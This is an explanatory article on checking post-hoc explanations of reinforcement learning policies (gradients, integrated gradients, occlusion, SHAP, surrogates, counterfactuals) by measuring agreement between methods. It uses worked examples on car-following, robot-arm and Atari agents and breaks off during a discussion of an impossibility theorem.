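# Validating post-hoc explanations of reinforcement learning policies by agreement between methods

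## Policies, episodes and the main kinds of explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Engineers have trained policies to play video games, cool data centres, move robots and drive cars. Most of these policies are neural networks, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from a network's weights about why it produced a particular action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers on this problem. Many of them concern post-hoc explanations, which researchers construct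 after training and without changing the policy.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) describes a controller that drives a simulated car along a single-lane route with changing speed limits. About 300 metres in, the controller eases off, and the explanation method attributes most of the reduction to one input, the distance to the next speed limit. That explanation sounds right, but there is no record of the true reason to check it against. No programmer wrote a rule about slowing down for a lower limit. Training set the values in a network with seven inputs and two layers of 256 units, and the rule, if there is one, is spread across its roughly 68,000 adjustable numbers.

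Because there is no known correct explanation to compare against, a common check is to run another explanation method on the same episodes and see whether the two results match. How strongly a match supports the explanations depends on what each method computes.

### States, actions and values

The survey *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a car-following experiment in which the agent observes its distance to the car in front and the speeds of both cars. It can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and it earns reward for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding a collision. The example that follows simplifies this experiment and uses invented numbers.

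The state is the situation at one time step, and it consists of features. In this example there are three: a gap of 20 metres, the car's own speed of 25 metres per second, and the lead car's speed of 20. The policy, written $\pi$, turns these into probabilities for the three actions. After each action the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted:

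$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value makes distant rewards count for little.

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy also picks the first action, so it is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

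| Action | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.70 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Hold speed | 0.20 | 5 | −1.7 |
| Accelerate | 0.10 | 1 | −5.7 |

The state value is 0.70 × 8 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.10 × 1 = 6.7. Some policies don't output probabilities. For example, the controller that Liessner and colleagues trained outputs a single number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration).

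"Why did it brake?" can therefore refer to several numbers: the probability 0.70, the Q-value 8, the margin of 3 over holding speed, or the expected return of 6.7. The explained quantity is the one the explanation accounts for. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, sort the possible quantities into behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (what follows from it) and predictions (estimates of what will follow). They criticise earlier researchers for often leaving unclear which of these they were explaining.

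### How each kind of method produces its output

Most of the methods return an attribution, which is a list with one score per feature. Taking gradients is the way to get one that takes the least computation. If $F$ is the explained quantity and $x$ is the input, the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ measures how fast $F$ changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. A neural network library computes it for all features in one pass. But gradients can miss a feature that matters where $F$ is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only variable gets a score of zero. A braking score can saturate in the same way. If the policy is already certain to brake at a gap of 20 metres, one metre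 more or less doesn't change the braking score, so the gradient for the gap is zero.

Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs a reference input $x'$ that stands for the features being absent. For images they suggest a black picture; for the car it might be an empty road. The method walks in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

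$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example with $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the increase in the function. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice, computing the integral takes about 20 to 300 calls to the network. DeepLIFT, a related method, also compares the input with a reference, but it passes the differences back through the network layer by layer.

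Perturbation methods ignore the network's internals. They alter part of the input, run the policy again and record how far the output moves. Occlusion, the plainest version, covers a patch of an image with a flat colour. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that a grey square also adds edges and colours that were not there before, and they blurred the patch instead. If the ball in a game of Pong is inside the blur, the policy has less information about where the ball is. Their score for an image location is half the squared distance between the policy's raw action scores before and after the blur:

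$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the current frame blurred around $(i,j)$. Repeating the calculation at every fifth pixel and enlarging the result gives a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) also includes RISE, which perturbs the frame with many random masks, whereas Greydanus and colleagues move a single blur across it.

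LIME fits a small model to the results of perturbing the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for classifiers, but it needs only a function to query, so it can also be applied to a policy. The algorithm switches off random subsets of the input's components, records the output each time, and gives more weight to samples that are closer to the original input. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients, which serve as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues require the linear model to match the original model only near the input being explained, a property they call local fidelity. Switching off a word in a text means deleting it, but a speed reading has no obvious "off" value, so someone must choose a replacement.

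Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. For a policy the players are the features. Let $v(C)$ be the explained quantity when only the features in the set $C$ are known, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the features could become known:

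$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

For the braking decision, suppose the probability of braking depends on the known features as follows.

| Known features | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Gap | 0.40 |
| Own speed | 0.16 |
| Lead speed | 0.10 |
| Gap and own speed | 0.52 |
| Gap and lead speed | 0.46 |
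| Own speed and lead speed | 0.34 |
| All three | 0.70 |

With three features, the formula gives a weight of one third to the case where nothing else is known, one third to the case where both others are known, and one sixth to each case in between. For the gap, this gives 0.30/3 + 0.36/6 + 0.36/6 + 0.36/3 = 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.16 for the car's own speed and 0.10 for the lead car's speed. The three shares add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.10 and 0.70. Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total, that interchangeable players get equal shares, and that a player who never changes anything gets zero.

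A policy has no built-in output for a state with missing features, so a rule must supply one. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's output over the states it visits that share the known values. Another common rule fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which can produce combinations that never occur on the road. Computation is also difficult because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The speed-limit controller's seven inputs give 128 subsets, which is manageable. An Atari screen has far too many inputs to evaluate every subset, so practitioners approximate. The software methods for doing this are usually called SHAP. Some sample subsets, and others exploit the structure of the network. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra network to predict the Shapley values of any state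 directly.

Liessner and colleagues used SHAP. At one time step in their test run, at 270 metres, the controller accelerates fully, with an action of 1.0. The base rate, meaning the action with no features known, is 0.08. The car's own speed contributes −0.78, its previous acceleration 0.09 and the current speed limit 1.45. The other four features together contribute the remaining 0.16.

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the policy. The analyst collects states and the actions the policy took in them, then trains a model such as a decision tree to predict the action from the state. The path through the tree explains a braking decision, for example "gap under 30 metres, own speed above lead speed, therefore brake". Trees are the most common form. Of the 34 surrogate papers Saulières counts, 17 use trees and the rest use graphs, programs, rule lists or equations. The standard quality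 measure is fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action. A tree with high fidelity can still use different features from the policy if the two sets of features are correlated.

Counterfactual methods look for a small change to the state that would have changed the action. For example, the policy would have held its speed if the gap had been 31 metres. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches exactly for the smallest such change by querying the policy on neighbouring states, then on their neighbours, and so on. It also maps the connected region of states around the original in which the action stays the same. For a fully trained agent picking up a passenger in a taxi game, that region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell changed the action. The changed state may be one the agent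 could never reach, and exact search works only for states made of discrete values. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) uses a method that needs less computation for a policy that plans delivery rounds. It uses the gradient of the margin between the chosen action and its best feasible rival to estimate which small change would close that margin, then reruns the decision to check whether the action changes.

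The remaining family of methods ranks time steps by importance. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) adapted to neural-network agents in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, selects states by the spread of their Q-values. In the braking state the best action is worth 8 and the worst 1, so the choice matters a lot. On an empty road all three actions might be worth about the same. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two methods that estimate importance from the final reward instead. AIRS trains a network on stored episodes to estimate how much each state contributed to that reward. StateMask trains a network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this does little harm to the final reward, and treats those steps as unimportant. All of these methods rank time steps rather than features,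 so their output can be compared only with another ranking of time steps.

### Faithful, plausible, or merely in agreement

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to policies, where a faithful explanation shows what really drives the output. They point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human labels of the "correct" reason do not help either, because they record what the model should have used, and a good explanation must also cover the model's mistakes.

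Most checks on explanations of policies have assessed whether the explanations seem plausible. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that researchers typically make saliency maps for one agent on a few states and interpret them by eye. Liessner and colleagues likewise judged their results by whether the contributions made sense to someone who knows about driving.

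Judging an explanation by whether it looks plausible can mislead, as the Pong agent studied by Greydanus and colleagues shows. Watching it play, they thought it was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen before shooting at the top. The saliency maps showed that, as it lined up the shot, it relied on almost nothing except the position of its own paddle, not even the ball. They attribute this to the ball and the opponent moving deterministically, which lets the agent win with a memorised routine. A reviewer who expected to see the ball highlighted would have rejected the map. An odd-looking explanation can come from an odd policy or a bad method, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished the two.

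Faithfulness cannot be measured directly because nobody can observe the reasoning that an explanation is supposed to describe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Many of these proxies measure how the output changes when the features an explanation ranks highest are deleted or kept. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that any two of three established faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

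Agreement is the measured similarity of two explanations of the same policy on the same states, for instance how closely their rankings of the features match. The calculation uses neither a person's opinion nor the policy's inner workings. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) gave the name "agreement as evaluation" to the practice of grading one explanation method by its match with another. They studied text classifiers, and they object to the practice because, they argue, without a known correct ranking, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar.

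People validate explanations by agreement between methods because it requires no ground truth, which does not exist for a trained policy. It also requires no human labels, which are expensive and only measure plausibility. A saved policy and a file of past episodes are enough, so nobody needs access to the environment. This matters in a factory or on a public road, where a test could mean driving the car again with its distance sensor masked. Many teams already have scores from a second method. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), for example, uses SHAP as well as gradients to explain a controller for industrial compressed air. A few methods, including StateMask, do need a live environment, so they can't be included in a comparison that uses only logged episodes.

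### What "the same episodes" requires

The policy has to be frozen before two methods are compared, because an agent that is still learning keeps changing, and methods run at different times would be explaining different functions. Liessner and colleagues stopped training, ran the finished controller on newly generated routes, and computed SHAP values from the recorded states and actions. They decided against random inputs because random values may form combinations the agent never trained on.

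The methods need to be compared on a logged episode, because replaying the episode for each method can produce different states. A policy that brakes with probability 0.70 will at some point draw a different action, and the states will differ from then on. The log has to contain the input exactly as the network received it. For the Atari agents, that is a cropped greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels, scaled to values between 0 and 1. Those agents also carry a memory from frame to frame, so the log has to include either the preceding frames or the contents of the memory. Otherwise, the same frame will produce a different output. The log also has to include the action taken, because some methods explain that action and others explain the most probable one. If the car held its speed at a step where braking was more probable, the first kind of method would explain holding speed and the second would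 explain braking.

Finally, methods need to be compared on the same time steps, and some methods cannot cover every step. Afifi's counterfactual search runs only when a feasible alternative exists, which happened in 74 to 86 per cent of steps, depending on the policy. An analyst who compares its results with gradients averaged over the whole episode is comparing different sets of decisions. Afifi also reports how well one method's explanations match across copies of a policy trained from different random starting points. This is useful, but agreement here means a match between different methods explaining the same policy.

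## Why two correct explanations of one action can differ

Two methods can be applied correctly to the same logged states and still give different scores for the same action. Such disagreements are common, and many do not result from an error in either method. The methods may explain different quantities or replace missing features in different ways. The features may depend on each other or act jointly. Two features may also have scores so close that sampling noise determines which ranks higher. An analyst can test for each of these causes, and several of them reveal something about the policy.

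### Different explained quantities

Suppose the state has two features, $A$ and $B$, and the agent chooses between two actions with these Q-values:

$$Q(a_1) = 10A + B, \qquad Q(a_2) = 10A$$

At $A = B = 1$, the Q-values are 11 for $a_1$ and 10 for $a_2$, so the agent takes $a_1$. With zero as the reference input, an attribution of $Q(a_1)$ gives 10 to $A$ and 1 to $B$. An attribution of the margin, $Q(a_1) - Q(a_2) = B$, gives 0 to $A$ and 1 to $B$. The rankings are opposite, but both are correct, because $A$ sets how much return the agent can expect whichever action it takes, and $B$ is the only reason to prefer $a_1$. Many policies convert action scores to probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between the scores. If this policy does so, $A$ has no effect on the probability of $a_1$ either.

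Gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all linear in the explained quantity, so an analyst can test for this cause by subtracting one attribution from the other. The attribution of $Q(a_1)$ is (10, 1) and that of $Q(a_2)$ is (10, 0). Their difference, (0, 1), is the attribution of the margin. This works only if both attributions use the same reference input. It doesn't work for the saliency score of Greydanus and colleagues, which squares the changes in the action scores. In this example, that score is 100 for $A$ and 0.5 for $B$, although $A$ never affects the choice.

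Explaining "the expected return" can mean explaining an outcome or a prediction, which Beechey and colleagues treat separately. To explain an outcome, they hide features from the agent in the current state only, let it act on the remaining features, and calculate the return that follows. To explain a prediction, they hide features from the estimator of the return and leave the agent's behavior unchanged.

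In the example, a vehicle follows road signs that each show a direction and a distance to the destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle loses one point for each turn and earns ten for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The vehicle turns right at the first junction, but a left turn would have reached the destination by an equally long route. The Shapley values at the first junction are as follows.

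| Explained quantity | Nothing known | Both known | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: return the vehicle gets | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimate of the return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both features help determine the turn, so both get credit for behaviour. Neither gets credit for the outcome, because both turns earn 8. Both get negative credit for the prediction, because an observer who sees neither feature would guess 8.5, the average of the two junctions, while an observer who sees either one can tell that the vehicle is at the junction with the lower return.

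The signs can also conflict in less contrived cases. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with two-letter codes made of A and B. After guessing AA, the agent learns that one letter is correct and in the right place. This clue gets positive credit for the next guess and for the return because it narrows down the code, but negative credit for the predicted return because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code instead of two. In noughts and crosses, a good player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is zero in every state and every square gets zero credit for it. But the outcome explanation gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, which the agent has to block.

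Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues point out that this explains predictions, and a reader who takes it as an account of behaviour will misunderstand the agent. They find another problem in studies that apply SHAP to the number of the chosen action. If 0 means brake, 1 means hold speed and 2 means accelerate, hiding features and averaging might produce 0.4, which corresponds to no action. Explaining the probability of each action avoids this problem.

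### Different definitions of absence

Methods can also disagree when they explain the same number. Let the score for braking be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

It rises with either feature until it reaches 1, then stays there. The input is (1, 0.5) and the reference input is (0, 0).

| Method | Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The sum is 1.5, past the cap, so the score is flat | 0 | 0 |
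| Occlusion | $1 - f(0, 0.5)$ and $1 - f(1, 0)$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Average of 1 and 0.5; average of 0.5 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | Both slopes are 1 for the first two thirds of the path | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All four calculations are correct. The gradient is zero for both features because the score has saturated. Occlusion assigns $x_2$ zero because $x_1$ alone reaches the cap. The Shapley value gives $x_2$ some credit because it averages over both orders of adding the features, and $x_2$ raises the score when it is added first. Integrated gradients scales both features up from zero together, so they share the credit in proportion to their size until the score reaches the cap.

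Without the cap, the score would be $x_1 + x_2$, and occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients would all return (1, 0.5). Their disagreement therefore shows that the features can partly replace each other. That is useful to know about a safety-critical decision like this one, where the car would still brake if $x_2$ failed.

Even without the cap, the gradient would differ from the other three methods because it measures a slope rather than a contribution. For the score $3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks $x_1$ first, but the contributions relative to zero are (3, 10), which rank $x_2$ first. A controller that receives some inputs in metres and others in metres per second has the same problem. Before comparing a gradient with the other methods, the analyst should multiply each of its components by the difference between the input and the reference.

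The choice of reference matters just as much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the score $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients returns (0.5, 0.5). With the reference (1, 0), it returns (0, 1), because only $x_2$ has changed. Changing the reference can also remove a disagreement between methods. In the capped example, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all return (0.5, 0) with the reference (0, 0.5), because only $x_1$ differs from the reference.

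Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general account of why such methods differ. They prove that eight common methods all fit a simple linear model $g$ to the original function $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits. The coefficients of the fitted model are the explanation. The methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. The plain gradient matches slopes in a vanishingly small neighbourhood. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, matches them in a wider one. Integrated gradients matches slopes along the line between a zero input and $x_0$. LIME and KernelSHAP,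 a sampling version of SHAP, switch features on and off and match the outputs instead. These two differ only in how much weight they give each combination of features. DeepLIFT does not fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues derive from this what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another where its largest error is at least the distance between $f$ and the closest linear model. If $f$ is linear, that distance is zero and one explanation can fit everywhere. A trained policy is almost never linear, so picking the best method requires first deciding which changes to the input matter. For a car, those might be sensor errors of half a metre or the complete loss of a sensor, and the two require different neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues propose, as a minimum requirement for any method, that some setting of its noise must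 recover $f$ exactly when $f$ is linear.

A single method can produce conflicting results when its settings change. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that finds flooded areas in radar images. They covered parts of each image and recorded how the predictions changed, varying only the size and shape of the covered patches and what replaced them. The replacements included the lowest value in each channel, patches from elsewhere and the same pixels in shuffled order. Some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. The study used an image model, but saliency maps for game-playing agents depend on the same settings.

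For a policy, the obvious reference values often describe real situations. A speed of zero describes a stationary car, and a black pixel on an Atari screen is usually background. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black reference image every black pixel gets a score of zero, even if the agent relies on that part of the screen being empty. Rerunning both methods with several shared references, such as an empty road, the average state and a sample of logged states, can show whether the reference caused the original disagreement. It did if the methods agree under each shared reference and each method's explanation changes when the reference changes.

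### Features that depend on each other

A robot arm's joint angles determine the position of its hand. A method that hides the joint angles but keeps the hand position needs a rule for filling in the angles. The marginal rule ignores the known features, while the conditional rule averages over states that share their values. The causal rule treats the known features as if someone had set them by force, which changes only the features they influence.

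A small invented example shows how the rules differ. The joint angle and the hand position are always equal, with an average of 0 and a current value of 1. One policy outputs the joint angle and ignores the hand position, and the other does the reverse. Each pair below gives the Shapley value of the joint angle, then that of the hand position.

| Rule for hidden features | Policy that uses the joint angle | Policy that uses the hand position |
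|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Causal, with the joint moving the hand | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Suppose only the hand position is known, and the policy uses the joint angle. Under the marginal rule, the joint angle could still be anything, so the average output is 0 and the hand gets no credit. Under the conditional rule, a hand at 1 implies a joint at 1, so the hand position is as informative as the joint angle and gets half the credit. Under the causal rule, setting the hand position doesn't change the joint angle, so the hand gets no credit. For the other policy, which uses the hand position, the causal rule gives the joint half the credit because moving the joint moves the hand.

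The conditional rule cannot distinguish these two policies. The marginal rule can, but only by evaluating the policy with the joint at 1 and the hand at 0, which is physically impossible. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional rule because it avoids such impossible states. They accept that it can give credit to a feature the policy never uses, but argue that such features are rare because a trained network usually makes some use of every input. They also prove that, when some features are hidden, the conditional average is the closest possible approximation to the original policy in mean squared error. The right rule depends on the purpose: the marginal rule suits someone deciding which sensor to remove, who needs to know which inputs the network uses, while the conditional rule suits someone asking what information the decision is based on. Sarpong and Commey call the marginal rule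 "interventional", a word that other researchers use for the causal rule.

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared two of these rules on a trained policy that controls a robot arm to move a lever to a target angle. The policy observes eight numbers: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs three joint movements and a command to open or close the gripper. The researchers trained it in two simulators and then ran 15 episodes on the real arm. They explained the policy's action at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever, with both KernelSHAP, which uses the marginal rule, and causal SHAP.

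KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the two distances, and causal SHAP to the joint angles. During the pull, KernelSHAP gave the distances over half of the total credit for three of the four outputs. Both sets of features show where the arm is, so the methods mostly divided overlapping information differently. The difference was more serious for the lever's current angle, which causal SHAP ranked lowest overall while the arm was grasping the lever. Remman and colleagues found this curious, since controlling the arm requires knowing where the lever is. They suspect that causal SHAP passed some of the angle's credit to features earlier in the causal order.

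Causal SHAP relies on the analyst's assumptions about which features influence which. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joints, then the gripper and the distances, then the lever's angle. The software required them to include links they doubted, such as an effect of the joints on the gripper. They favoured causal SHAP because its results matched human intuition better, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. Three moments from one policy are too few to show how often the two methods differ.

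One useful check is to compare the credit two methods give to an independent feature, because dependence between features cannot explain a disagreement there. In the study, the target angle is chosen at random and doesn't depend on any other feature, and both methods gave it about the same credit in all three events. Another check is to merge the dependent features into one and recompute the credit. In the invented example, a combined "arm position" feature gets a credit of 1 under all three rules. If merging removes the disagreement, the methods agreed about the information and differed only in how they shared the credit within the group.

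### Interactions between features

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. In the braking example from the previous section, the two speeds interact because the lead car's speed matters mainly in comparison with the car's own. Learning the lead car's speed alone did not change the probability of braking, but learning it when the car's own speed was already known raised that probability.

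A method can handle this in three ways. It can count only what a feature does alone (the pure effect), count everything that disappears when the feature is removed last (the full effect), or share the interactions out, as Shapley values do. For the braking decision, the results are:

| Feature | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Own speed | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
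| Lead speed | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Pure effects sum to less than the true total of 0.60 because they leave out the interactions, while full effects sum to more because they count the interactions more than once. All three columns rank the features in the same order here, but a different policy could easily reverse that order. A method based on pure effects would also wrongly show the lead car's speed as irrelevant.

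*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) defines disagreement between explanations of the same quantity. It compares explanations of single decisions only with each other, and explanations of overall behaviour only with each other. Two explanations then disagree if and only if they differ because of how they mask features or how they handle interactions. The definition assumes exact calculation and covers only methods that work by masking, which excludes plain gradients.

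The function $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, in which $X_2$ and $X_3$ are either −1 or 1 and $X_4$ tends to be close to $X_3$, shows how two correct explanations can differ. The pure effect of $X_1$ is zero, because its positive and negative effects cancel over the two values of $X_2$. Its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Among cases where $X_2 = 1$, both effects are $3x_1$. For $X_4$, the marginal rule gives $2x_4$, and the conditional rule adds a term because $X_4$ helps predict $X_3$. Looking only at cases with the same value of $X_3$ removes that term.

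Herbinger and colleagues prove that both observations hold generally. If two explanations use the same masking rule, their difference for any feature is a weighted sum of the interactions involving that feature. If they handle interactions the same way but one uses the marginal rule and the other the conditional rule, the difference comes entirely from dependence between the features. So these methods would agree if the policy had no interactions and the features were independent.

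Their algorithm uses this to search for regions of the input space where two explanations agree. It starts with all the data and tries splitting it at many values of each feature. It keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement within the two sides, repeats this on each side, and then undoes splits that helped too little. They tested it on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, comparing several pairs of explanations for three types of model. A single split reduced the disagreement to between 21 and 42 per cent of its original size. Three levels of splits, which produce at most eight regions, reduced it to between 2 and 16 per cent. When the explanations differed over interactions, one of the main splits was between working days and other days, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

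The algorithm creates the agreement inside each region by design, so the regions themselves are often more informative. In a policy, a split might separate the steps where the robot pushes the lever from those where it pulls, and show that the policy uses the same input differently in each phase. Herbinger and colleagues tested only models of tabular data, so this remains to be tried. They also warn that effects that change gradually may need many regions, and that memory use grows with the square of the number of data points.

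A simpler test is to compute the pure and full effects of each feature. This takes one evaluation with no features known, one with all of them known, and two for each feature. For the seven inputs of the speed-limit controller, that is 16 evaluations instead of the 128 that exact Shapley values need. If a feature's pure and full effects are equal, interactions are unlikely to explain a disagreement about it, although interactions of opposite sign can cancel. If the two effects differ widely, methods will probably disagree about that feature, and the analyst should report the interaction.

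### Sampling noise and near-ties

The remaining cause is sampling error, which occurs even when the definitions are the same. KernelSHAP, LIME and RISE all estimate their scores from random samples, so two runs with different random seeds give different scores. When a method estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orderings.

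Small errors matter most when two features have similar scores. In the braking example, the two speeds have Shapley values of 0.16 and 0.10. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error of the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A single run then puts the two features in the wrong order about 20 per cent of the time. Two runs of the same method disagree about the order about 32 per cent of the time, as would two methods with identical definitions and the same noise. With 16 times as many samples, a wrong order would be very rare.

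If two features' true scores are equal, as they are for direction and distance at the first road junction, no number of samples will show which feature ranks higher, so the analyst should treat them as tied. To check for ties, the analyst reruns each method with several seeds, measures the spread of the difference between the two scores, and ranks one feature above the other only if the difference is clearly larger than its spread.

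Checking that the scores add up to the right total catches only some errors. The check is useful for integrated gradients, because a total that differs from $F(x) - F(x')$ shows that the calculation used too few steps along the path. KernelSHAP forces its scores to add up to the right total, so the check passes even with far too few samples. A poor model of the data also causes errors, which more samples or repeated runs cannot correct. The conditional rule depends on which states occur together, and Beechey and colleagues note that in large environments this distribution has to be learned from the agent's experience.

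### When a disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey turn these considerations into a principle. A disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a rule for absent features, a reference input, a path and a distribution of perturbations. Otherwise, they argue, it reflects the analyst's choices. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different things, and it would be strange if they matched. They recommend four steps for investigating a disagreement:

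1. Check that both methods explain the same number and use the same features, for example pixels in both cases and not pixels in one and whole objects in the other.
2. Compare their rules for absent features and their reference inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps find no difference that could explain it.

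For the lever study, this procedure stops at the second step. KernelSHAP and causal SHAP explained the same outputs with the same eight features, but they used different rules for hidden features. Their different rankings are therefore not evidence that either calculation went wrong.

A disagreement between differently specified methods does not by itself show that either is wrong, but an analyst who discards every such disagreement loses information about the function being explained. For example, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the score $x_1 + x_2$ but disagree when that score is capped. The analyst's choices are the same in both cases, so the disagreement comes from the change in the function. The theorems of Herbinger and colleagues support this, since they show that each disagreement comes from interactions or dependence that a simpler model would not have.

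The four steps also miss a case where both explanations are correct. Occlusion and Shapley values can use the same output, features, reference and rule for absent features, with both computed exactly, and still return (0.5, 0) and (0.75, 0.25) for the capped score. The fourth step would count this as a substantive disagreement. The distribution of perturbations differs because occlusion removes one feature at a time, while Shapley values use every combination. The principle mentions this distribution, but the procedure has no step for it. Comparing pure and full effects before the fourth step would fill the gap.

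### What the impossibility theorem proves

Sarpong and Commey also cite a theorem from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The theorem is instead about whether a user can infer from an attribution how a model behaves near a given input, for example whether a larger gap would make the car more or less likely to brake.

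The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference distribution. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

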